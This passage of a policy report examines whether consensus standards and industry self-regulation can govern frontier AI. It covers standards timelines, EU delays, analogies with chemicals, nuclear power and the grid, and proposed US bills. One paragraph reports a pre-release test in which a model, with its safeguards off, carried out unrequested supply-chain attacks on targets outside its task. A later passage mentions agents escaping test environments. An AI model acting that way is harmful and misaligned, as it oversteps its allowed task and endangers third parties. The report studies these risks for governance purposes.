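The executive order is a binding instruction to agencies, so it belongs to none of these kinds. It required them to create the benchmark and the framework, but developers remained free to ignore both.

The benchmark comes closest to a technical standard, since it gives the government a fixed test for models. If it counts as one, it is a government-unique standard. A consensus body would have struggled to produce a secret test because its process has to be open.

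The Accord could lead to private standards, since its signatories have promised to write some. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body writes rules for its own members and usually enforces them, as one already does for American stockbrokers. Its rules could be stricter in practice than a voluntary standard because it could punish members for breaking them.

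Standards written by the six companies alone would not be voluntary consensus standards. Customers, independent researchers and smaller developers would have no say, so the process would lack openness and balance. To gain the legal preference for consensus standards, the companies would have to include those groups on fair terms or take their draft to an existing standards body.

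## Whether consensus standards can keep pace with frontier AI

Standards committees usually need two or three years to finish a document, while frontier AI models can change substantially in a few months. This mismatch is a serious problem for tests and limits that depend on what current models can do. It matters less for standards on record-keeping, management and security, which go out of date more slowly. The larger obstacle to setting limits on dangerous capabilities is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk reliably.

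### The argument from speed

The case against consensus standards for frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consensus bodies take years to write a standard.
2. The abilities and risks of frontier models change within months.
3. A standard written for old systems misleads people who apply it to new ones.
4. Consensus standards for frontier AI therefore come too late to be useful.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. The third is true of only some standards, so the conclusion is too broad.

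### How long ISO and IEC take

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) puts the usual time to develop a standard at 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, which the ITU considers too slow for AI agents. ISO's planning documents give similar figures, and in an older one ISO allows up to two years on an accelerated track and three on the default track.

Those limits may understate the wait. Members first vote for three months on whether to start a project, and ISO requires a majority of the participating countries to approve it and at least five to nominate experts. In another planner, ISO starts counting time only after that vote and sets aside about 20 weeks at the end for a final ballot and publication, or 16 if the committee can skip the ballot.

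ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, took almost a year to get from public comment to publication. British readers had until 2 January 2023 to comment on the draft, according to the AI Standards Hub (2022). The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), followed on 22 September, and ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December, 350 days after the British deadline. SC 42 had already spent time proposing and drafting the standard before the comment period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after those comments had closed.

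Related standards have also been slow. In October 2024, ten months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, a companion standard for the bodies that certify companies against it was still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2024). On 2 July 2024, ISO/IEC opened the vote on starting a guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024). Nearly two years later, in June 2026, it was still consulting its members on a draft with the same description and a new number. The document is only a "high-level framework".

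ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee above SC 42, takes a more favourable view. Its *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes the committee's standards as "timely" and counts more than 3,600 of them, but that count does not show how long each one took to develop.

Moving the work to a government agency would not necessarily make it faster, because some technical questions take years to settle no matter who makes the final decision. NIST took about eight years to go from its call for post-quantum encryption methods to the first finished standards.

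### How fast frontier models change

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people need to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

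These figures are rough. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figures are also based on a 50 per cent success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker.

Estimates of the growth rate also differ. METR's January figures imply that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would grow about twentyfold during an 18-month standards project and nearly 400-fold during a three-year one. Growth may slow before then, but a committee can't safely assume it will.

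Results on particular risks are more useful to a committee than task length, which does not measure danger directly. In September 2026 the UK institute reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assigned task. According to The Next Web, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent.

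The increase might reflect greater skill, less restraint or both, and the simulation does not show how often the public version would carry out such attacks. But a committee that knew only Sol's result might have treated them as a minor risk, and Astra was on the market within months of Sol. On both measures, models changed considerably in less time than a committee needs to approve a draft.

### Which standards go out of date

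A fixed test can go out of date because models become too good for it. Suppose a committee had adopted METR's tasks in January 2026 as the permanent measure of what agents can do. By May, the strongest model had reached the level at which METR stops trusting its results. Later models might all score similarly, and a buyer could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

A test can also miss risks from abilities that earlier systems lacked. A 2023 test for AI travel products might check whether a chatbot recommends real flights. It would have no reason to check whether the chatbot opens employees' medical files if the chatbot had no access to files. If a developer later added that access, the product could still pass the test, and the buyer would learn nothing about the new risk from the result.

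An old test is still useful because an agent that fails it probably has the fault the test was designed to find. A pass becomes less informative, however, and that is the result a developer will advertise.

Management standards last longer because they contain little about particular models. The rules in ISO/IEC 42001 on responsibility and internal audits make as much sense for an agent as for a chatbot. According to the AI Standards Hub, standards bodies generally review their documents at least every five years. That would be far too long for a set of test questions, but ISO/IEC 42001 would be due for review by December 2028, and nothing suggests that its main requirements will be obsolete by then.

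ISO/IEC 42001 stays current partly because it leaves the hardest decisions to each company, including how much risk to accept. The third premise therefore applies mainly to standards with specific tests and limits, which would also give outsiders the most information about a model.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union has tied its AI law to consensus standards much more closely than the United States has. The European Commission requests a standard, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write it through a joint committee. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the steps as drafting, public enquiry, a vote and publication. The Commission then checks the text against the law. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

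Citation gives companies a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their approach is good enough.

The standards have arrived very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). After CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission updated the request in June 2025. The briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026, which seems more plausible for a request updated in June 2025. Only one standard was ready by August 2026.

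That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It had taken more than three years from the request. The standard deals with how a company organises its work, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". As at ISO, a management standard was among the first to be finished, and standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come.

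The need for consensus was only one cause of the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also blames the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and legal requirements that no international standards work had covered. In a separate article, Smith describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part. The committee also started work before the EU published the final AI Act in July 2024.

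In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up standards development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The published standard might therefore contain mistakes that someone had found during the enquiry. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

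The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman recorded that the Commission, citing data protection and copyright, told a complainant that the committee's minutes and participant list circulate only among participants. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

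The late standards helped delay the law. The European Parliament and Council wrote in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that delays to the standards and to national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI uses, such as hiring and policing, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products moved by 12 months to 2 August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

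The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have applied since August 2025, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year. Following the code helps a developer show compliance but does not earn a presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested a standard now and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would be ready in early 2030.

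Europe's experience supports the complaint about speed, but it also shows that a legislature can impose duties before the standards exist. A legislature that makes companies depend on unfinished standards comes under pressure to postpone the duties. American lawmakers would face the same pressure if they made a federal AI duty depend on a test that SC 42 had not yet written.

### Faster routes and what they give up

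Organisations can publish technical advice faster if fewer people have to agree to it. NIST published its October 2026 incident practices about five months after the workshop that informed them. Participants in an ISO or CEN workshop can approve a workshop agreement without a vote by member countries, often within about a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, can publish a paper as soon as its members are satisfied with it.

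| Route | Balance | Appeals | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standard | Required | Required | Federal agencies must prefer it if it is suitable |
| NIST guideline | NIST consults widely but decides alone | No committee appeal | None until another rule adopts it |
| Workshop agreement | Depends on who attends | Weaker than for a full standard | Little by itself |
| Industry-forum paper | Mainly developers | Usually none | None by itself |
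| European fast track | Smaller drafting group, then public enquiry | No formal vote if the enquiry goes well | Full, once the Commission cites the standard |
| European Code of Practice | Experts decide after consultation | No standards vote | Helps to show compliance, without the presumption |

Speed also varies within a route. The AI RMF is a guideline, but NIST took the full two years Congress allowed to produce it, which is as long as ISO's accelerated track takes. A narrow document on a problem that participants already understand will usually take less time than a broad framework, whoever writes it.

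The loss of balance matters most when the people writing a test have a financial interest in making it easy. If developers met at an industry forum to write a test for AI travel agents, they might agree within weeks to check only whether the agent books the right flight. A buyer worried about private files would not be there to object. That buyer could at least attend a workshop, although a small company might not hear about it in time.

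Giving up the appeals process is less serious when a document is voluntary. A developer that finds a mistake in a NIST guideline can ignore that part and write to NIST. If an agency puts the same guideline into a contract, the developer may lose a sale because of the mistake, so it needs a way to challenge the guideline.

An organisation can publish a document quickly and put it through a consensus process later. NIST is trying something similar by giving standards bodies early drafts. Companies may build products around the first version and then resist changing it, which makes a hurried choice by a few people hard to undo. ISO limits this risk for its workshop agreements by reviewing them after three years and withdrawing them after six, unless they are converted into a more permanent kind of document.

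### A stable standard with a changing test

A committee could also standardise only the parts of a test that change slowly and let another organisation update the rest. A standard for AI travel agents might specify how to record every step, who may run the test, what counts as an unauthorised action and how to report uncertainty. It would refer to a set of test trips that a laboratory replaces every few months. When agents became able to make payments, the laboratory could add trips involving payment details that could be stolen, without the committee having to revise the standard.

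NIST already does something similar in cryptography. FIPS 140-3, the standard for encryption products, relies on separate NIST publications for the list of approved encryption methods, so NIST can add or remove a method without replacing the main standard.

This arrangement would address much of the third premise, but it moves power from the committee to the laboratory. The laboratory could change which products pass by choosing harder or easier trips, and the committee's rules on balance and appeals would not automatically apply to that choice. The committee could require the laboratory to explain each change, hear complaints and publish retired questions so that outsiders could check them for mistakes.

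Changing the test also makes scores harder to compare. Suppose one agent opens a private file in two of 1,000 trips on the spring test, and a newer agent does so in five of 1,000 on the autumn test. The newer agent may be worse, or the autumn trips may be more tempting. The laboratory could find out by running the older agent on both tests, if its developer still made it available. This takes staff and computing power, and NIST is short of both.

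The law can also limit the benefit of updating a test. A federal regulation adopts a particular edition of a standard, so a regulator could not automatically give legal force to every later version. Purchasing is more flexible, because an agency can name the latest test each time it invites bids.

### What committees can write now

The Biden White House's 2024 roadmap tied the choice between research, guidelines and formal standards to the maturity of the science. By that test, the main subjects for frontier standards fall at different stages:

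| Subject | Ready for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and the contents of incident reports | Formal standards | People can agree on what to record without agreeing on how dangerous a model is |
| Protecting model weights | Formal standards for most controls | Established computer security methods apply |
| Agents' identity and permissions | Guidelines, with standards for stable parts | The security goals are familiar, but the protocols are still changing |
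| Running tests and reporting results | Guidelines, then standards | The statistics are well understood, but good test tasks are harder to design |
| Agents' conduct in a defined task | Guidelines with frequently updated tests | Testers can define a violation, but new abilities create new ways to commit one |
| How much a model helps with weapons | Research and early guidelines | Safe substitutes may not predict real use well |
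| General limits on dangerous capabilities | Research | No agreed measure connects a test score to the chance of harm |

If developers recorded incidents in the same way, investigators could see whether AI agents from several companies were failing for the same reason. A standard record would also help researchers design better tests, because they would know which failures happen outside the laboratory. Committees could begin work on a standard record without waiting for agreement on the harder questions.

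For the last two subjects, a faster committee would not help much. Suppose it could approve a limit on weapons assistance in a week, such as a rule that a model must not raise a novice's score on a laboratory exercise by more than 10 per cent. Nobody could yet say with confidence whether a model just under that limit was safe, or whether one just over it would help a real attacker.

Even with better science, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The ITU notes that questions of value, such as what counts as fair, are hard to settle through standards procedures when countries have different laws. The same difficulty would arise with weapons, because two delegations could accept the same estimate of the danger but disagree about whether a model's benefits to medicine justified it.

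## Whether private leadership protects the public from frontier risks

The most serious objection to private leadership on frontier risks is that a standards committee could set a lenient limit even if it knew exactly how to measure the danger, because the companies on it would have to pay for a strict one. This objection is largely right. Companies in other industries have run safety programmes that seem to have worked, but the best example was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, and no American regulator has that role for frontier AI.

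### Why a developer might prefer a weaker standard

Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $50 million and lowers the chance that its new model causes a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average the testing prevents $100 million of harm, so the public would want it done. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the testing saves it only $20 million on average, and it would be $30 million better off skipping the testing.

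On a standards committee, that developer's competitors would have the same reason to oppose the extra month, and the committee needs general agreement. Even if the committee recommended the month of testing, developers could ignore it, because the standard would be voluntary. The members know this, so they may settle for a week of testing that everyone will accept, a weaker standard than the public would have chosen.

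### Liability, insurance and reputation

Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. A developer that ignored the AI RMF might therefore lose a case even if its competitors had ignored it too.

This works less well for disasters. In the example, a court could award the victims $10 billion, but they would collect only $2 billion. They would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker, who might have used several.

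An insurer has more reason than a court to act early, and it can demand testing before it sells a policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that if the law required frontier developers to insure themselves, the industry could police itself through the insurer. Nuclear power already has a similar system. Federal law requires operators to carry $500 million of insurance for each site and to share the cost of any damage beyond that, up to about $16 billion in total, so every operator could have to pay for another's carelessness. Frontier developers have no such duty, and according to the paper, they are likely to take "significantly lower than efficient levels of care" unless they have some way of policing one another.

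Reputation also matters. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations imposed them on members only in industries the public distrusted. But the public often judges an industry as a whole, so a careless company can benefit from the trust its careful competitors earn. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem as free riding. A code may also attract companies that want cover for poor performance.

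### Committee balance and agencies' freedom to go further

Consensus rules are supposed to stop one interest from dominating. For safety standards, ANSI's usual measure is that no membership category should hold more than a third of the seats. Suppose a committee on AI agents has five developers, five business customers and five researchers or consumer advocates, and approves a text by a two-thirds vote. The developers cannot pass a weak text alone, but they can block a strong one if a single customer joins them, and a customer who expects the strong text to raise prices may well do so.

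Balance therefore protects the public better against a bad standard than against a missing or weak one. It also does little for people who neither develop nor buy AI but might be harmed by an attack that uses it.

Federal agencies can require more than a private standards committee does, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did with bunk beds. Congress had given the commission authority over bunk beds, but few agencies have similar authority over frontier models outside their own contracts.

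### Developers that ask for binding rules

Several developers asked for mandatory rules in 2026, which seems odd if developers want weak standards. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on OpenAI's behalf that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment, and said that industry standards should complement the law, not replace it. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

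The requests fit the incentives argument better than they first appear to. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a faster competitor, but it would lose far fewer if the law made every competitor do the same. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that it would be unwilling to follow alone.

Critics close to the White House told reporters that the companies wanted rules to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. OpenAI's proposal would exempt start-ups and small developers, which weakens that charge but doesn't disprove it. President Trump took a different view, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

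Companies' specific proposals are more informative than their general support for regulation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic privately offered lawmakers a draft bill in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and would either cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge. The bill would bar other agencies from suspending a model, possibly because Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

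Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about what appears to be OpenAI's blueprint. Under that plan, NIST's AI centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed a deadline. Developers could easily meet this requirement if the centre were understaffed. Both companies have therefore accepted mandatory rules, but their proposals give the government only narrow power to stop a release.

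### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 to repair its reputation. Members of the industry's trade association had to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention, but at first the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties. Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that his research covered 1,500 chemical companies and controlled for plant size and products. His research found that members had reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

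In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether belonging to a self-regulation programme changes companies' behaviour or merely gives poor performers cover. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

In a later and even less favourable study, economists tracked 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and weighted each plant's pollution by toxicity. They estimated that participation raised pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, compared with similar plants whose owners did not take part. The exact figure is uncertain because companies that join may differ from those that do not, and an earlier version of the study gave increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations. The association added outside certification in 2005, but members' emissions did not fall any faster as a result. This is a warning for AI audits,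 because an auditor can confirm that a company follows a code without making the code any stricter.

The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports a 19 per cent reduction in the most serious class of process accidents and says its members are four times safer than manufacturing as a whole. These figures concern accidents and worker safety, so they do not contradict the findings on pollution. But the industry selected them itself, and comparing members with all of manufacturing cannot isolate the programme's effect.

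Nuclear power provides better evidence that self-regulation can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

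INPO's influence also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the owner's top executives soon left. INPO could not have closed the plant, but its criticism was hard to ignore while the NRC kept the plant shut.

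American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000. This figure mainly measures reliability, but a plant that rarely has to shut down unexpectedly is also likely to be safer. INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement, because the NRC tightened its rules and stronger companies bought weaker plants in the same period. INPO's peer reviews and the NRC also both missed a fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid to a thin steel lining.

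### Four ways to divide the work

Defenders of the present model can reasonably reply that private committees need not do everything. They can write the technical text while someone else decides whether it is good enough and makes companies follow it. The main alternatives divide these jobs differently:

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who approves | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
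| Present model for AI | Private committees, sometimes from NIST drafts | The committee | Anyone the developer chooses | Customers and courts, if anyone |
| Electric grid | An industry-based body | A federal commission | The industry-based body and its regional partners | The same bodies and the commission |
| Nuclear peer review | The operators' institute | The institute | Engineers from other companies | Peers and the insurer, with the NRC behind them |
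| Licensed verifiers | Verifiers choose methods to reach public goals | The government licenses the verifiers | The verifiers | The government, the verifiers or both |
| Direct federal rules | A federal agency | The agency | Government evaluators or licensed verifiers | The agency or a court |

### Industry drafts that a federal commission can reject

The electric grid had voluntary standards for decades. The industry founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout. In August 2003 about 50 million people lost power, and investigators found that several companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes how NERC then changed from a voluntary council into an organisation with mandatory standards.

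Congress made the change in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. NERC's drafting teams, drawn largely from industry, write a standard, and industry and other groups vote on it. FERC then reviews, approves and enforces the standard, according to its *Reliability Explainer*. FERC can send a weak standard back or order NERC to address a particular danger, but it cannot write the standard itself. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

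According to course material from EZ-pdh, the law also requires NERC to be independent of the grid's owners, operators and users, who must follow the rules, but to ensure "fair stakeholder representation" in the selection of its board and in its committees. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes the design as a novel use of industry self-regulation.

Under this model, developers could draft a test for AI travel agents, but a commission could return the draft if the test checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. NIST could continue in a familiar role, supplying test methods, sitting on drafting teams and advising the commission on whether a test measured what it was meant to measure. Congress would have to pass a law like section 215, because no federal body now has the power to approve AI standards and enforce them against every frontier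 developer.

The critics' best evidence comes from Texas. After a freeze disabled power plants there in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended better protection against cold, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and by the state's count 246 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August. So even a body with binding powers relied on voluntary action against a known danger for a decade. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) says public scrutiny of NERC faded along with the memory of the blackout.

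### A peer-review institute for AI

Frontier developers could found an institute like the nuclear power industry's INPO without waiting for Congress. Its staff, joined by engineers from rival companies, would inspect each developer's training runs, security and incident records. NIST could provide test methods and have different teams examine the same model to make inspectors' judgements more consistent. The institute would be most useful for problems that outsiders rarely see, such as an agent escaping its test environment before release.

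*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI models while they run, finds that several methods of proving how a company behaves cannot work under self-regulation without an independent certifier, because outsiders have no reason to trust the proof. Industry has an advantage only in monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, presumably because developers already have that text. The paper adds that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

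Antitrust law is the first legal obstacle, since competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking it. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bill in July that would cover agreements to delay or limit the release of high-risk models solely to reduce security risks. Companies would have to give written notice first. They could coordinate through NIST's AI centre or the Frontier Model Forum.

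Such a law would permit cooperation but not create the pressure that made INPO effective. American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions in the 1980s, so engineers who inspected another company's plant were not usually helping a competitor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They also have no equivalent of the NRC. A developer that received a bad rating could leave the institute and keep selling its model, unless Congress required membership before release or gave a regulator the power to act on the findings.

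INPO's secrecy would also be a problem. Keeping the ratings private probably makes operators speak more frankly, but the public then has to trust a group of companies to discipline itself. Senator Adam Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that letting technology companies regulate themselves has already failed on social media.

### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

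Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) specifies that the government would set the goals, such as a maximum rate of harm, and the private regulators would invent ways to reach them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the same goals.

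The arrangement could produce better tests than a committee would, because a verifier that found a cheaper and more accurate test would win customers. It fails if the government cannot tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, because developers would then choose whichever was least trouble. *Both eyes open* (2023) used a mathematical model to compare ways of paying verifiers. Paying them only when they caught unsafe companies worked badly, because companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the verifiers looked, and verifiers would have little reason to improve their methods. The paper favoured paying verifiers by default but withholding the reward if they missed a danger they should have found.

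The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse, because a verifier with five equally large customers would risk a fifth of its income by offending one. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in June that, with about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends a voluntary system in which developers that submit to review by a licensed private body receive some protection from lawsuits. It acknowledges that much of the body's expertise would have to come from the companies under review. Its possible remedies include requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. It also notes the opposing view that ordinary liability law is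 more effective and less burdensome.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest Congress has come to this model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the version introduced in July would apply its strictest duties to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier that could examine its safety plan and records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Breaking a suspension order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

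The bill's weak point is the test that verifiers would apply, which treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, had praised the June draft that preceded the bill for a different approach, in which NIST's AI centre would decide what risk was acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts.

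NIST's role would also differ between the two versions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that the June draft would have had the centre both write voluntary guidelines and license the verifiers. The July bill gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, which would leave NIST free to develop and compare test methods. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing too little to establish the office on which the scheme depends. The Government Accountability Office would provide a partial check on the verifiers by reporting every year on whether they remained independent of the AI industry.

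### Federal rules and licences

Congress could instead let an agency set the rules and decide whether a developer may release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two such proposals from early December with a revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model and would rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

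The SAFE AI Act would change NIST's AI centre more than any other proposal would. It would make the centre a regulator, with the power to limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and to require people to keep meaningful control of AI research. The companies that now lend the centre models and advice might then become more guarded. Congress could avoid this by giving the new powers to a separate office and leaving NIST to supply the tests, much as NIST now measures reference materials without regulating food.

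Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, but criticises the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. The act would also need far more government testers than NIST's centre now employs. If Congress required approval for each release but paid for too few testers, officials would have to delay safe models or approve some they had barely examined.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to borrow a principle from nuclear safety that would require developers to show that a model's risks fall below a set threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model. But without a reliable way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster, a regulator who applied the principle strictly might approve almost nothing, while one who applied it loosely would let developers pass with optimistic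 assumptions.

Other proposals give NIST little or no part:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit models to the Energy Department before release and hand over code and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define "AI company".
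- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It followed the Hugging Face breach, but its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and that breach began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

Opponents of licensing fear that it would slow American developers and favour companies that can afford the paperwork. Officials could also withhold a licence from a company they disliked, and the administration's disputes with Anthropic make this risk more than theoretical. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's supposedly voluntary measures already amount to a licensing regime. If so, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the present arrangement. The July version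 of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would give a developer a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had to justify an order against it.

Any of these laws would need support from both parties. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities in the new Congress at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ordinary legislation usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 Senate votes. In early December, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor and the other two main bills had none.
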